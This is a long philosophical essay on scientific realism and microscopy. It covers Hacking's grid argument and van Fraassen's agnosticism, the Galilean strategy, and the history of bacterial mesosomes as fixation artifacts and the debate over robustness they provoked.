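Van Fraassen can avoid even this concession by describing the input in observable terms. People can see both the specimen on its metal grid and the photographs. He can accept as a regularity that this specimen gives similar photographs in both instruments, and he will then expect the next pair to be similar too, as Hacking does. The regularity does not explain why the dots form this pattern and not some other, but he would reply that nobody is obliged to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the argument from coincidence "reveals only the unstated premise" that persistent similarities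 must have a true explanation, and he rejected that premise.

Hacking does not need a premise this strong. One can accept that some regularities have no explanation and still think these matching photographs are far more likely if there is something at those places in the slice. The agnostic can resist only by declining to say how likely it is that anything is there. Van Fraassen's view permits this, but the same refusal applies to everything too small to see. It therefore gives no reason to doubt a dense body more than any other microscopic thing, and does not help a biologist tell a granule from a speck of stain.

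Duncan and Lugg accepted this division of labour. On their account, van Fraassen can let microscopists separate real structures from artifacts in their usual way and still ask whether it is reasonable to believe in the structures they call real. The common-input objection is then a problem for a realist who claims that everyone must believe in them, but it is a reason to distrust an image only when two instruments share a mechanism that could produce the same error in both.

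### Is the argument of the grid circular?

Hacking had defended trust in the microscope by appealing to how people made the grid, and his account of how they made it partly by appealing to what the microscope shows. Van Fraassen objected that each belief then rests on the other. To say that people made the grid by photographic reduction already implies that the reduction worked, which is the point in dispute. Duncan and Lugg agreed that Hacking had simply assumed that photographic reduction produces microscopic grids.

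As a criticism of what Hacking wrote, this is fair. But two things that cannot vouch for themselves may still support each other if a comparison between them could have failed. Suppose that someone thinks the shrinking process is as likely to be reliable as not, thinks the same of the microscope, and treats the two questions as unconnected. Suppose also that if either is unreliable, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the drawn letters will appear in the eyepiece anyway. Before anyone looks, the probability that both are reliable is 0.25. After the letters appear, it is

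0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

The 1 in 100 figure has to include the chance of errors that cancel out, such as a shrinking process that reverses the letters and a microscope that reverses them back. Using a dozen different microscopes makes this less plausible, because each would need the same compensating fault. The calculation will not persuade an agnostic who refuses to give any starting probability to claims about things too small to see.

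Diffraction provides better evidence about the shrinking because it does not rely on a microscope. When a narrow beam of green light shines straight through a common platelet grid, with one square every 127 micrometres, the first diffracted beam leaves at an angle whose sine is 0.55 / 127, or about 0.0043. On a wall five metres away, neighbouring spots are about 2.2 centimetres apart, which anyone can measure with a ruler. If the shrinking had ruined the regular spacing of the squares, the pattern would be smeared or missing.

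This test doesn't reveal the letters, and it relies on a formula from optics. But people can test the formula on gratings with lines coarse enough to count by eye. They can also test the shrinking process at sizes they can see, and then follow it to smaller sizes.

### The Galilean strategy

The philosopher Philip Kitcher described this kind of reasoning in *Real Realism* (2001) and named it the Galilean strategy. According to Magnus, he was answering an argument, used by many empiricists, that we should not rely on any method for things we cannot observe. Their reasons are that we should rely only on methods we can check independently, and that we can check a method only on things we can observe.

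Galileo had a similar problem in 1610, when he had to convince people that the points of light his telescope showed near Jupiter were moons and not artifacts. He could point the telescope at a distant building and let his critics confirm the details by walking closer. After such tests in Venice, none of them worried that the telescope would fail in London, but they thought the sky might be different from the earth.

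Kitcher found two parts in Galileo's answer. The first was that everyone could see details through the telescope that only sharp-eyed people could make out without it, and some of these details were in the sky. The second was a catalogue of changes in the heavens, which people had believed to be unchanging. This weakened the reason for thinking that the sky was special. Galileo also gave out telescopes, and their users' observations became more and more consistent with one another.

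Magnus put the general strategy in the form of an argument about any method M:

1. M gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between the things we can check without M and the things we cannot.
2. The current reasons for thinking that this boundary affects M's reliability are mistaken.
3. So M gives correct answers about things that we cannot check without it.

He then applied it to a series of Hacking's grids, from one that anybody can read to one too small for the keenest eyes. A person of average eyesight can check the largest grids unaided, and a sharp-eyed friend can check some smaller ones. The microscope shows all of these correctly. It is no different when the next grid is slightly too small for the friend, so we should believe what it shows there too. This removes the circularity from Hacking's argument, because the larger grids test both the shrinking process and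 the microscope against the naked eye.

Real grids lie close to this boundary. At reading distance, good eyesight can separate points about 0.07 millimetres apart, so squares 0.127 millimetres wide are just large enough to make out, but the strokes of the letters inside them are not. A good light microscope can separate details about 350 times finer. It does not become less reliable at the limit of eyesight, because nothing changes in a lens when it forms an image of something smaller. That limit may still be a sensible place for a cautious person to stop believing.

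### Magnus's missing premise

Magnus thought that the strategy needed strengthening. Its second step only removes reasons for expecting a difference, and an empiricist may fairly ask why the burden of proof should fall on those who expect one. He therefore added the premise that there is a significant positive reason to think that M's success on things we can check extends to things we cannot. People expected a telescope to work in London because they had positive reasons to believe that the difference between Italy and England has no effect on optics, not merely because nobody could think of an objection.

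For the microscope, he found a positive reason in the instrument itself. A microscope is the same physical object whether someone uses it to read the date on a penny or to look at a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Even if the user changes the lens, the new one may be made of the same glass and ground in the same way.

This reason is weaker than it looks. A microscopist who had tested an instrument on coarse gratings, and who did not know Abbe's theory, would have had no reason to expect trouble when using the same instrument in the same way on finer ones. Yet below a certain spacing the lines disappear, and under the wrong conditions false ones appear. Knowledge of how the instrument forms images justifies trusting it beyond the range of the naked eye, and for a light microscope it also shows that this trust should stop at about 200 nanometres. Magnus is therefore right to demand a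 positive reason, and optics provides a better one than the sameness of the instrument does.

In 2001 van Fraassen wrote that he would not mind very much if people gave up agnosticism about what light microscopes show, provided they kept it for electron microscopes. He thought his view would survive if people drew the line in a somewhat different place. Magnus replied that the line would not stay there. Light and electron microscopes both show the coarser features of a specimen, so people can compare them down to the limit of the light microscope and then trust the electron microscope a little beyond that limit.

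The overlap supports this step only if the makers did not use those same features to adjust the electron microscope, so the calibration objection returns here. The extension is also much longer, because comparison with light stops at around 200 nanometres and an electron microscope can resolve details about 2,000 times finer. A grain of stain a few nanometres wide would not affect a comparison at coarse scales, but it might look like a structure at the finest ones. This is a known reason to think that the boundary matters, so Magnus's second step does not hold until microscopists have dealt with the problem by other means, such as changing the stain. The strategy gives good support to belief in dense bodies, which at 150 nanometres are close to the region where the instruments overlap, but much less to belief in the finest details of a micrograph.

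Kitcher himself wanted to extend the strategy to things nobody can ever see. People often form theories about things temporarily out of sight and later find out whether they were right. He claimed that the successful theories usually turn out to be true, and that we may therefore infer the truth of successful theories about unobservable things too. He counted only success at prediction and intervention, over a wide range of tasks that leave little room for error, and he excluded success that comes from errors cancelling out. Without such limits, as Magnus remarked, the belief that evil aliens will strike down anyone who lights a cigarette would count as successful if it helped someone give up smoking.

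Magnus accepted the strategy for instruments but not for theories. Unlike two uses of one microscope, two successful theories share no material or mechanism, so there is no similar reason to expect that what holds for theories about visible things will hold for other theories. The strategy therefore supports the local realism that Hacking defended, about particular things under particular instruments. Van Fraassen had made a related complaint about the scope of the grid argument. Duncan and Lugg quote his remark that an electron is "so unimaginably different" from a little grid that Hacking can hold with tweezers.

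### Inference to the best explanation

Van Fraassen's last point was that the argument of the grid is an inference to the best explanation. It concludes that the microscope is accurate because an accurate microscope explains the image better than a malign demon does. In *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, Reiner and Pierson reached a similar conclusion about Hacking's separate argument that electrons are real because physicists can manipulate them. They thought it depended on the same rule as other arguments for realism and was just as weak.

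Miller reconciles this verdict with Hacking's denial by distinguishing two uses of explanation. Hacking denied that we should believe in electrons merely because theories about them explain physical phenomena. But the reality of electrons may still be the best explanation of why physicists are so good at working with them. The argument from coincidence can be read the same way.

Even if the argument is an inference to the best explanation, it may still be a good one. Some common objections to such inferences have less force when applied to microscope images than to whole theories. Magnus quotes Peter Lipton's point that scientific explanations usually give causes, while the truth of a theory does not cause its success. But a dense body does cause both images, as the mouse causes the scratching in van Fraassen's example.

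His worry about the best of a bad lot also has less force here. Either something at those places in the slice is responsible for both patterns of dots or it is not, so one of the two possibilities must be true. Some of the worry remains, because the second possibility covers every shared cause of error, including those nobody has thought of. To judge how likely such a cause is, microscopists need experience of how images go wrong. Miller takes a similar view of explanation in general. A court that infers guilt from fingerprints relies on knowing how crimes usually happen, so its inference can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

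Van Fraassen can still accept that there is a mouse and suspend judgement about the dense body. His charge counts against Hacking's claim to have found a route to realism that avoids the disputed rule, but it gives no reason to think this particular image is misleading.

### Formally correct but unsatisfying

Kusch judged that van Fraassen's replies were on target, but noted that many if not most readers, and Hacking, remained unconvinced. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, called the reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying" and tried to improve it on van Fraassen's behalf.

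Seager started from van Fraassen's idea of immersion, that scientists can speak and reason as if a theory were true without believing what it implies about unobservable things. Seager thought this was more like entering a virtual reality than learning a language. The comparison covers what people do with instruments as well as what they say, and it offers some answer to the argument that van Fraassen had not addressed. A visitor to a virtual world can become very skilful at picking things up and moving them about without believing that they exist. In the same way, an agnostic could inject fluid into a cell and watch it ooze from the needle.

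The comparison with a virtual world shows that skilful interference does not force anyone to believe, but it does less to explain why two instruments agree. Objects in a virtual world stay where they are and look the same from different angles because a programmer arranged it, and a visitor can find this out. Nobody arranged for the electron and fluorescence microscopes to show dots in the same places. Seager's agnostic can keep working without asking why the dots match, but a biologist who suspects an artifact has to ask, because the answer determines which experiment to do next.

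## Mesosomes, an artifact that many micrographs showed (1950s–2003)

In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see bags of folded membrane inside bacteria. They named these mesosomes and took them for organelles, the working parts of a cell. Mesosomes appeared with more than one fixative and in images made in more than one way, but by the early 1980s microbiologists had concluded that preparing the bacteria for the microscope was creating them. Hacking's argument from coincidence relies on *robustness*, the agreement of several different methods on one result. Since 1993 philosophers have disagreed about what the mesosome case means for robustness.

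### An organelle with too many functions

In 1953 Chapman and Hillier cut thin sections of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* and saw dense "peripheral bodies" close to where a new wall was growing across the cell. They guessed that the bodies helped to build the wall, but could not see that they were made of membrane. Better methods of fixing bacteria with osmium tetroxide and embedding them in resin followed in 1958. In 1960 Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and called it a mesosome, or "middle body". Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam, preferred "chondrioid", because she thought these bodies were the bacterial version of mitochondria, the compartments in which animal and plant cells extract energy from food. Nanninga, who worked for her, recalls these names in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023).

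Biologists later proposed that mesosomes produced energy, secreted substances, fixed nitrogen, carried out photosynthesis and formed spores. The idea that attracted the most interest was that they helped separate the copies of a cell's DNA. In 1963 Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin had proposed that a bacterium attaches the two copies of its chromosome to its cell membrane, which then grows between them and pushes them apart. Mesosomes often seemed to touch the DNA in sections of *Bacillus subtilis*, so Antoinette Ryter suggested that they were the attachment points, and that each one split in two when the cell divided. *Mesosomes* (Greenawalt and Whiteside, 1975), a 59-page review, still called them "membranous bacterial organelles".

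According to Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974), in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, biologists had inferred most of the proposed functions of mesosomes from their location and number. Nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that clearly occurred only in mesosomes, which made it hard to purify them and test the proposals.

### Freezing cells without fixing them

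Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracture, a technique that needs no chemical fixative. The microscopist freezes the cells, breaks the frozen block in a vacuum, and evaporates a heavy metal such as platinum onto the broken surface at an angle. The metal piles up on one side of every bump and leaves a shadow on the other. The microscopist then cleans away the cells and views the metal film, called a replica, in the electron microscope. The technique's inventors had found that frozen yeast cells could go on growing after they thawed, so the images seemed to show cells that had been alive when they were frozen.

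Interpreting the images was harder. The technique's inventors thought the break ran along one of the membrane's surfaces, while Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it split the membrane down the middle. Branton was right, but Nanninga remembers that people were slow to accept this because Branton was contradicting the authorities on the technique.

*Structural Features of Mesosomes* (Nanninga, 1968) described mesosomes in frozen cells in some detail, including the blunt protrusions on their surface. Nanninga later became doubtful. By 1971 he was reporting only a few mesosomes in young, unfixed cells, but many in cells he had treated with osmium tetroxide before freezing. He suggested that mesosomes might exist in living cells but need a fixative to hold them together, or that the fixative might disturb the cell's handling of its membrane and so cause mesosomes to form.

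The findings met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences. Nanninga says that he softened his opinion in print. He ended *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (1971) by advising only that "some care is needed in drawing conclusions" from fixed material. According to one of her former doctoral students, writing in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, van Iterson saw confirmation of the DNA model in the same sort of pictures that left Nanninga sceptical.

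### Counting mesosomes

To test Nanninga's second explanation, Higgins and Daneo-Moore grew *Streptococcus faecalis*, a round-ended bacterium that divides about every half hour, and counted only cells that the knife or the fracture had opened lengthwise through the middle. Most of their figures were based on at least 50 cells.

In thin sections, mesosomes appeared in 78 per cent of cells fixed with glutaraldehyde, which links proteins to one another, and in 66 to 68 per cent of those fixed first with osmium tetroxide. When cells given the same fixatives were frozen and fractured, the figures were 72 and 65 per cent. In unfixed cells the figure ranged from 2 to 20 per cent and averaged 5.3, about 92 per cent lower than in fixed cells. The table gives the percentage of fractured cells with mesosomes after the main treatments. Glycerol is a syrupy alcohol that microscopists often add to cells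 before freezing.

| Treatment before freezing | No glycerol | 20% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| None, cells kept at 37 °C | 2 | 27 |
| Cells poured over ice | 6 | 50 |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72 | 63 |
| Osmium tetroxide, cleanest fractures only | 65 | 55 |

Higgins and Daneo-Moore nevertheless concluded that mesosomes were real. They proposed that the break usually goes straight through an unfixed mesosome, making it indistinguishable from the surrounding cell contents, and only occasionally follows its surface, making it visible. Fixatives and glycerol would make the break follow the surface more often. Because chilled cells with glycerol showed mesosomes half the time, and in much the same places as fixed cells, they thought the mesosomes must have been there all along.

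They reported a difficulty with this explanation. If fixatives and glycerol change how membranes break, one might expect the cell's outer membrane to break differently too, but it did not. They replied that the two membranes might differ in chemical composition and surroundings. This was possible, but they had not tested it here. Glycerol-treated cells are also poor evidence of what untouched cells look like. A 20 per cent glycerol solution and sudden chilling are both drastic changes for a bacterium, so the treatment that made mesosomes common in unfixed cells may have created them, as a fixative does.

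They had a better argument against the idea that the cell builds mesosomes while it is being fixed. Using radioactive ingredients, they showed that both fixatives quickly stopped the cells from making DNA, RNA, protein and new membrane, so the cells could not have grown a new organelle. But the experiment did not address whether cells could fold membrane they already had. The same measurements gave some reason to suspect this, because the fixatives could make cells lose material already built into their membranes, and glutaraldehyde did so more strongly as its concentration rose above 0.25 per cent. Higgins and Daneo-Moore used 2 to 3 per cent glutaraldehyde for their micrographs.

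### Sections of frozen cells

Two years later the same laboratory added glutaraldehyde to cells and froze samples at intervals to follow how mesosomes appeared over time (Higgins, Tsien and Daneo-Moore 1976, *Organization of mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells*). Mesosomes became more frequent at a rate related to how fast the fixative was linking the cells' proteins. They appeared first at the edge of the cell, usually attached to the membrane of the growing cross-wall. Their bodies then moved while the attachment points stayed in place.

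One would expect an artifact to develop this way, but a believer in mesosomes could say that the fixative was gradually making them visible. To decide between the two accounts, microbiologists needed an image of unfixed cells that did not depend on the path of a fracture.

In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues froze bacteria so that the water in them turned to a glass instead of crystals, adding glucose to prevent freezing damage. They then cut sections and examined them still frozen, without fixing, drying or staining them. Cutting frozen material damages it severely, but the damage always follows the direction of the knife, so they could recognise it and allow for it. Details down to about 3 nanometres were visible in the cell's envelope. In *Staphylococcus aureus* they could measure the 5.5-nanometre-wide membrane under the cell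 wall. A mesosome, as a bag packed with such membrane, ought to have been easy to see whichever way the knife passed through it.

They confirmed that mesosomes are artifacts, which "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation". Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy had already concluded this in 1981, in a paper whose title called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts". Two of Dubochet's co-authors, Beate Menge and Karl Lickfeld, had published a paper in 1974 on how to preserve the mesosomes of *S. aureus* in a "close-to-life" state.

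The frozen sections also changed the look of the nucleoid, the region of a bacterium that holds its DNA. Conventional preparation shows it clearly, but in fast-growing frozen cells it was an ill-defined central area about as dense as its surroundings. Nanninga had already seen the same thing in freeze-fractured cells and said that the nucleoid was hard to see but not absent. Nobody concluded that bacteria have no DNA, because geneticists and chemists had ample evidence for it that did not come from microscopes. They had nothing comparable for mesosomes. A method's failure to show something is evidence against it only when there is good reason to think the method would show it. There was good reason in the case of mesosomes, because the frozen sections resolved the adjacent membrane.

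### What the agreeing techniques shared

Thin sectioning and freeze-fracture both use a transmission electron microscope, but they produce contrast in different ways. In a stained section, heavy metals bind to the cell's own material and scatter electrons. In a freeze-fracture replica, the metal never enters the cell, and the image shows the relief of a broken surface. A clump of stain in a sectioned cell could not leave a bump in the frozen surface of another cell. By Hacking's standard the two processes are reasonably unrelated, although less so than imaging with electrons and imaging with fluorescent light.

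With glutaraldehyde fixation, mesosomes appeared in 78 per cent of sectioned cells and 72 per cent of fractured cells. Without the fixative, they appeared in only about 5 per cent of fractured cells. If each figure comes from 50 cells, chance alone would often produce a gap of 6 points but almost never one of 67. The frequency of mesosomes therefore varied with the fixative rather than the imaging method.

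As with the dense bodies in platelets, the agreement showed only that the microscope had not produced the structures. The bags of membrane were in the fixed bacteria, but microbiologists wanted to know whether they had been in the living ones. Sections and fractures of fixed cells were not independent evidence on that question, because fixation could have produced the bags in both.

It is more surprising that two fixatives agreed. Osmium tetroxide reacts mainly with fats and glutaraldehyde with proteins, so no common reagent explains why both produced membranous bags near the cross-wall. The mesosomes were loose bags of tubes and bubbles after glutaraldehyde, but tight, onion-like and about half to two-thirds as large in area after osmium. Most observers, though, would have treated these as differences in the details of the same organelle.

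Different treatments may produce the same artifact because membranes can distort in only a few ways. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures Induced by the Membrane Domain of HMG-CoA Reductase*, a study of stacked membranes in cells other than bacteria, repeatedly found convoluted membranes after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. It proposes that the fixative draws water out of a compartment without shortening the surrounding membrane, so the membrane has to fold. If bacteria behave similarly, any treatment that shrinks the contents or loosens the envelope will push spare membrane inwards, whatever its chemistry. That would make it less preposterous than Hacking thought for unrelated processes to produce the same false pattern, because the pattern would come from the material and the processes would only trigger it.

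### Interference did not help either

Hacking also put weight on interfering with a specimen and seeing the expected effect. Microbiologists did this with mesosomes. Higgins and Daneo-Moore had shown in 1972 that mesosomes shrank when DNA synthesis was blocked, and grew when protein synthesis was blocked but DNA synthesis continued. In the 1974 experiments, half an hour of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that blocks protein synthesis, nearly doubled the average area of a mesosome in cells fixed with osmium. Higgins and Daneo-Moore took the ability to regulate the size of mesosomes as a sign that mesosomes were real.

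The inference went wrong because the experimenters had manipulated the living cells before fixing them. Mesosomes grew only in cells that had stopped making protein but still took up glycerol for their membranes. Such cells presumably have more membrane than they need, which gives the fixative more to fold. The size of the artifact therefore reflected a real effect of the drug on the cell.

Microbiologists still see mesosome-like structures, and an artifact can be good evidence about a specimen once people know what produces it. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* describes *B. subtilis* grown with diaphorin, which inhibits its growth. The structures were frequent in treated cells, some of which were full of them, and inconspicuous in untreated cells. The paper treats mesosomes as artifacts of chemical fixatives, but notes that antibiotics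 and antimicrobial peptides often induce them too, which suggests that these agents alter the membrane.

### Palade's particles

Comparing two fixatives had helped cell biologists before. Fixatives can make the contents of a cell clot, and a clot may look like a structure. George Palade, one of the first to study animal cells with the electron microscope, worried about "the perennial and arduous question of artifact versus reality". When he noticed small dense particles in his micrographs, some attached to membranes inside the cell and others loose, he checked that they appeared with two different fixatives, and he published the result in 1955. The particles were ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

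Palade's comparison tested whether a structure was real in the same way as the comparison of osmium with glutaraldehyde in bacteria. Two fixatives agreed in each case, so their agreement alone could not have shown which structure was real. Palade also knew that the particles were especially plentiful in embryonic cells, fast-multiplying cells and gland cells. That pattern alone would not have shown that the particles were real either, since mesosomes also varied with what the cell was doing.

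The decisive difference was the biochemical evidence. Within a few years biochemists had broken cells open, collected the particles, found that they were rich in RNA, and shown that newly made protein appeared there first. No one found a substance specific to mesosomes or demonstrated a function for them in a test tube. The two cases support Hacking's claim that the fit between microscopy and biochemistry convinces biologists more than the theory of the instrument does. It also follows that Palade's second fixative was a reasonable precaution but not a proof, because it ruled out clots peculiar to one reagent but not clots that any fixative would cause.

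### Did robustness fail?

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the episode against Hacking's kind of argument in a 1993 article, "Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes". *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarises his case. For 15 years electron microscopists treated the agreement among micrographs from various preparation techniques as support for mesosomes, and then decided that those techniques had produced them. Rasmussen also argued that microscopists had not used robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations", and would not have been justified in doing so.

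He compared the dispute to one that the sociologist Harry Collins had studied. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported strong gravitational waves, and other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector was any good, they needed to know whether there were waves for it to find, and to know that, they needed a good detector. Collins called this the *experimenters' regress* and claimed that experiments alone cannot break it. Similarly, freeze-fracture of unfixed cells doesn't show mesosomes, so judging whether it is a good technique requires knowing whether mesosomes are real.

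In the 1974 paper, cells fixed with osmium seldom fractured cleanly, and in most experiments only 8 to 14 per cent of them showed mesosomes. The figure of 65 per cent comes from the best fractures. Higgins and Daneo-Moore counted only cells whose contents looked finely granular, on the grounds that smeared or streaked cells rarely showed mesosomes. They may have been right that a smeared surface hides things, but they were judging a preparation partly by whether it showed mesosomes. The close match with thin sections, 65 per cent against 66 to 68, depends on that choice.

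Culp accepted the history up to a point but disputed the lesson drawn from it. On her reading of the fuller research literature, the more robust body of data did not support mesosomes, and electron microscopists used robustness, with good reason, to conclude that they were artifacts. In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp (1995) answered Collins directly by explaining how experimenters can escape the circle he described. She granted that nobody can interpret the raw output of a technique without some theory. But she argued that if several techniques rest on different theories, their agreement does not depend on any one of those theories, or even on an assumption that the whole scientific community shares.

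This describes well how the results divided. The techniques that agreed on mesosomes shared a chemical treatment, and the agreement broke down when microbiologists varied it. But Culp's remedy leaves open whether the techniques that counted against mesosomes were any more independent of one another. Freeze-fracture and frozen sections both begin by freezing the cell, which might destroy a structure just as a shared fixative can create one.

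There are reasons to think that freezing did not destroy the mesosomes. Cells that had been fixed and then frozen still showed mesosomes in 72 per cent of fractures, so freezing does not destroy existing mesosomes, at least once a fixative has hardened them. Frozen sections also preserved the other membranes well. And yeast can survive freezing, whereas no cell survives osmium tetroxide. Each of these is a reason to think that one procedure disturbs a cell less than another, and none depends on how many techniques agree.

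This is close to the view of Hudson (1999), who rejected Culp's account in *Mesosomes* and doubted that robustness carries much weight as evidence, a doubt he later extended into a general case against it. He thought that microbiologists had used what he called *reliable process reasoning*, in which they asked whether a procedure was reliable and, if they had grounds for thinking so, believed what it showed. Dubochet and colleagues argue this way when they defend their images on the grounds that the specimens were not fixed, stained or dried, and that knife damage can be recognised by its direction. On this view, one reliable procedure was enough, and agreement among several doubtful ones would not have outweighed it.

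Rasmussen replied in 2001 that the microbiologists had not used any constant method, and that experimental work in general shows a similar "methodological flux". Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, went back to the same research articles and found reliable process reasoning throughout. Two careful readers found flux and constancy in the same papers, which suggests that the papers mix different kinds of reasoning. Higgins and Daneo-Moore, for example, noted with satisfaction that freeze-fracture and thin sections "appear to yield the same answer", which is an appeal to robustness. A few pages later they reasoned about the process, arguing from how a fracture travels through a membrane. Nanninga, who had lived through the episode, commented that epistemologists disagree about thinking about science.

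Hudson's account explains better why the frozen cells prevailed, but it needs some of what Culp defends. Nobody knew in advance that a fixative could fold a bacterium's membrane into a bag. Microscopists learned this by comparing fixed with unfixed cells under one imaging method. A second imaging method gave the same result, so they could tell the first was not to blame. Varying one step at a time is more informative than collecting agreeing results because it shows which step the agreement depends on. Rasmussen is right that agreement among micrographs misled competent people for a long time. His example counts against anyone who treats each technique as independent evidence without asking what microscopists did to the specimen beforehand.

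### Mesosomes without fixatives

The word "mesosome" has recently come back. For *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (2026), Afonso, Botting and colleagues froze whole cells of a bacterium from drinking water, without chemical fixative, and imaged them from many angles. In about 35 per cent of the cells, the inner membrane folded into the interior, mostly at the tips, in curved shapes that connected in three dimensions. They argue that these folds are real, and cite similar ones that other researchers have found in frozen cells of *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, where the folds seem to accompany a faster metabolism when iron is scarce.

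These findings are not evidence for the mesosomes reported in the 1960s. Those were in bacteria with a single membrane and a thick wall, such as *B. subtilis* and *S. aureus*, and frozen sections of such cells did not support their existence. *Delftia* has two membranes, and its folds may be a different structure with the same name. Afonso and colleagues checked for artifacts by repeating the work on three separate cultures of each of two strains, and found the same folds at about the same places. But they prepared every culture the same way, taking the cells from a culture plate, suspending them in salt solution and then freezing them. Freezing some cells straight from the plate would show whether the salt solution contributes to the folding.

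## Microscope images compared with rainbows and reflections (2001–2026)

When microbiologists decided that mesosomes were artifacts, the micrographs stayed the same and only the interpretation changed. Van Fraassen thought anyone could leave open what a microscope image shows, even one no biologist doubts. His 1985 reply said little about what such an image is, but he gave an account of it in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) and extended it in his book *Scientific Representation* (2008).

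### Windows and engines

Early microscopists thought of their instrument as a window on an invisible world, and one of them, Henry Power, expected it to show the atoms of sunlight. Van Fraassen suggested thinking of it as an engine that makes new things for people to see. For example, when someone turns on an electromagnet under a sheet of paper strewn with iron filings, the filings jump into curved lines. A realist will say that the lines reveal a magnetic field, but everyone can agree that the apparatus has produced a visible pattern that a good theory must account for.

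Van Fraassen used light to show that someone can be agnostic without denying anything people have seen. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box into which a lamp shines without lighting up the walls or anything inside. A viewer sees only black until a lever moves an object into the beam and the object appears bright. Nobody sees the light itself, only the things it makes visible. Aristotle thought light was a state of the air or water between us and an object, namely its transparency, and not a thing at all.

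### The invariance test

A rainbow has no location in the landscape, though it looks like an arch standing there. Observations and photographs of a real arch taken at the same moment would all put it in the same place. If two people ten metres apart look at a tree 100 metres away, their lines of sight converge at about 6 degrees and meet at the tree. If they look at the top of a rainbow, each looks 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun. Because the sun is so far away, this direction is the same for both people, so their lines of sight are parallel and never meet.

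Van Fraassen called the rainbow a "public hallucination" because there is no arch, though many people see one and cameras record it. A rainbow differs from a dream because the angle between sun, observer and bow is the same for everyone.

A reflection in water is also a public hallucination, since there is no tree in the pond, but it is a copy of something. If someone whose eyes are 2 metres above a pond looks at the reflection of a treetop 10 metres above the water and 24 metres away, then by the law of reflection the treetop should appear at a spot on the surface 4 metres from the observer. The observer can check this with a tape measure, step back 6 metres, and find that the spot is now 5 metres away, as the law predicts. The observer can inspect the tree, the reflection and the viewpoint, and for van Fraassen the constant relations among them justify calling the reflection a picture of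 the tree.

He argued that with a paramecium, people can inspect the microscope image and their own viewpoint, but not the organism without an instrument. Anyone who calls the image a picture of a paramecium is therefore postulating the relations that involve the paramecium rather than discovering them.

Van Fraassen granted that microscope images, unlike rainbows, behave in ways that let us treat them as images of real things. He denied only that we must treat them that way. The diagram of images in his 2008 book places the microscope image among the copies, with reflections and shadows, but puts it in brackets, which Kusch explains as a sign of neutrality. In *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, Feser (2026) takes the classification as settled and objects that a copy needs an original, just as a tree's reflection needs a tree. The objection would succeed if van Fraassen had firmly classified microscope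 images as copies, but the brackets leave that open.

Van Fraassen's main example of a mistaken "must" came from physics. Early in the twentieth century, experiments on elementary particles gave results that looked like the traces of small, lasting objects. About fifty years later, physicists found that the number of particles can be indefinite and can depend on the observer's state of motion, which is not how objects behave. This shows that people can be wrong about what kind of thing an image shows, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that anything was there.

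### What looking feels like

The philosopher Paul Teller accepted the engine view for a spectroscope, which produces a record for people to look at. In *Whither Constructive Empiricism?* (2001), he denied that a microscope does anything similar, arguing that someone who looks into one sees the paramecium's tiny hairs, with no image in between. He compared insisting on an image to saying that people see private mental pictures instead of tables and chairs, an idea van Fraassen also rejects.

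Van Fraassen agreed about the experience but disagreed about what follows from it. If a camera sends the same view to a screen on the wall, people readily say that they are looking at an image, although the microscope works as before. He also distinguished what happens to someone from what that person takes it to be. For example, a man who trips over a marmot may think it was a cat. Teller's confident judgement that he is seeing a paramecium is likewise his interpretation of what is happening to him, and whether it is correct depends on what happens in the microscope.

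Feser thinks a microscope is less like a pond than like a drinking glass, much as Maxwell had compared it with spectacles and windowpanes. Someone who sees a bookshelf through a martini glass, however dimly, is looking at the books and not at an image in the glass. This comparison makes it natural to say that people see cells, but what people call seeing can change. Kusch points out that the standard American textbook on microscopy, which went through 17 editions between 1880 and 1941, deliberately avoided saying that we see through a microscope, because diffraction forms the image. He also reports that people often stop saying that they "see" distant galaxies or nanometre-sized objects in scientific images once they learn how much of the picture a computer added. We can't judge whether an image is accurate from whether people feel, or say, that they are seeing the object.

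### Assumptions in ordinary sight

In *Seeing the Unobservable*, Alspector-Kelly (2004) applied the point about postulation to ordinary sight. Someone who looks at a tree assumes that light has travelled according to the laws of optics and that the usual cues to distance are reliable. Those cues mislead in an Ames room, a distorted room in which two people of the same height look like a giant and a dwarf. If such assumptions make the paramecium doubtful, they should make the tree doubtful too.

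Kusch replied that there is still a difference of degree. People can inspect three things without instruments in the case of the reflection, but only two in the case of the microscope. Also, a child can see a tree without knowing about Ames rooms, but we expect an electron microscopist to know how images go wrong and to rule out the important errors. The second difference is real, but a microscopist who has looked for errors has better grounds for trusting a micrograph than most people have for trusting a glance.

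Alspector-Kelly also argued that people use the word "see" when a process is reliable and shows things as they are, which is why we speak of seeing with night-vision goggles or on television. According to optics, microscopes can be as reliable and accurate as the eye, and he thought empiricists should rely on science to determine how far experience extends.

Kusch answered that a constructive empiricist can read the same science as a description of regularities among visible preparations and visible images. Agnostics need to believe the theory of the human eye to say what is observable, but they need not believe the theory of the electron microscope. Kusch suspected that people find agnosticism absurd because a realist philosophy of microscopes shapes their experience of using one. This may be so, but agnostics also bring a philosophy to the microscope. Kusch's defence shows that agnosticism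 is consistent, which was all van Fraassen wanted.

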